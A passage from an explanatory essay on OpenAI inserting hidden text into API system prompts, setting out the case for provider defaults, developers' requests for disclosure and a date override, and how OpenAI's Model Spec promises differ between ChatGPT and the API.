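### The case for provider defaults

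Providers add text partly because many developers would otherwise leave it out. An OpenAI representative gave this reason in 2024 for adding the sentence about GPT-4o mini's knowledge cutoff, and said that the extra tokens were cheap and the company wanted things to "just work".

Safety is a better reason to insert text that developers can't remove. If developers could delete a system-level rule meant to protect teenagers, the rule would fail wherever they found it inconvenient. Safety doesn't justify inserting instructions about emojis or warmth. It might justify inserting the date, as Andon Labs speculated, but OpenAI has not publicly given that reason.

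A commenter, apparently from OpenAI, offered to look into a date override for Andon Labs but worried that adding many small options, each harmless alone, would make the API confusing. The commenter later told Andon Labs that the API team mostly favoured the override but had more urgent work.

### The case for disclosure and an override

Developers who object to hidden text argue that they can't debug faults caused by text they can't see, even though they face the consequences. The company whose translations turned into a statement about training data would not have found that sentence in its own prompt. Its customers had no relationship with OpenAI, so they would have complained to the company.

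Willison responded to the GPT-5 message by asking for official documentation. "I want to know everything that is being fed into the model," he wrote, adding that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what it contained. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, the developer of the scheduling agent went further, asking for a way to opt out of the date or, preferably, replace it, so that test prompts would exactly match those used in production.

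These requests call for different answers. Documentation adds no setting to the API, so the worry about complexity doesn't apply. A provider might have good reason to withhold the wording of a safety rule that attackers could exploit, but it could still announce when that rule changed. A rule about tables probably carries no such risk.

OpenAI's representative in 2024 largely agreed with the critics. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, the representative promised to recommend to the team a page listing every change to developers' prompts. The representative also said that on the API, unlike in ChatGPT, OpenAI would rather give developers control, including the power to make mistakes, than make "hamfisted attempts at helpful prompt manipulation". The changelog records the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but does not mention the inserted messages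 that users reported in all three.

An override is a bigger request, but the case for a date override is strong. Evaluators need it to repeat a test, and a developer who sets a false date mainly harms their own application. OpenAI had still not announced a date override in its changelog by November 5, 2026, and its later guide to GPT-6.2 doesn't list one among the new features.

The closest setting OpenAI has added is an experimental one for agents, introduced on October 30. If a developer turns it on, OpenAI periodically reminds the model of the current time. This is the opposite of what Andon Labs wanted, because it supplies the real time and doesn't let the developer choose another. But it is off by default, which shows that OpenAI is willing to make some information about time optional. The company also added many other settings in 2026, including one that keeps cached prompts for 12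 hours. Complexity therefore seems a less convincing explanation for the missing override than the commenter's second explanation, that OpenAI prioritized other work.

### What OpenAI promises its own users

OpenAI makes firmer promises about ChatGPT than about its API. In the October 2025 Model Spec, its promise to be transparent about significant changes in behaviour covers only its own consumer products. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in these products will never override any principle above the level of a guideline.

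OpenAI doesn't require API developers to follow the same principles, because the principles may not make sense in every case. It points out that users can always get a transparent experience from its own products. A customer who distrusts the garden shop's bot can ask ChatGPT about ants instead, but the shop has no such alternative because it can't build its bot on the ChatGPT app.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. This promise doesn't cover the API either. Nothing suggests that OpenAI compromises objectivity this way on the API, where the reported messages concern dates, formatting, length and tone. But a newspaper that uses the API to summarise political speeches can't check, because it can't read the inserted message.
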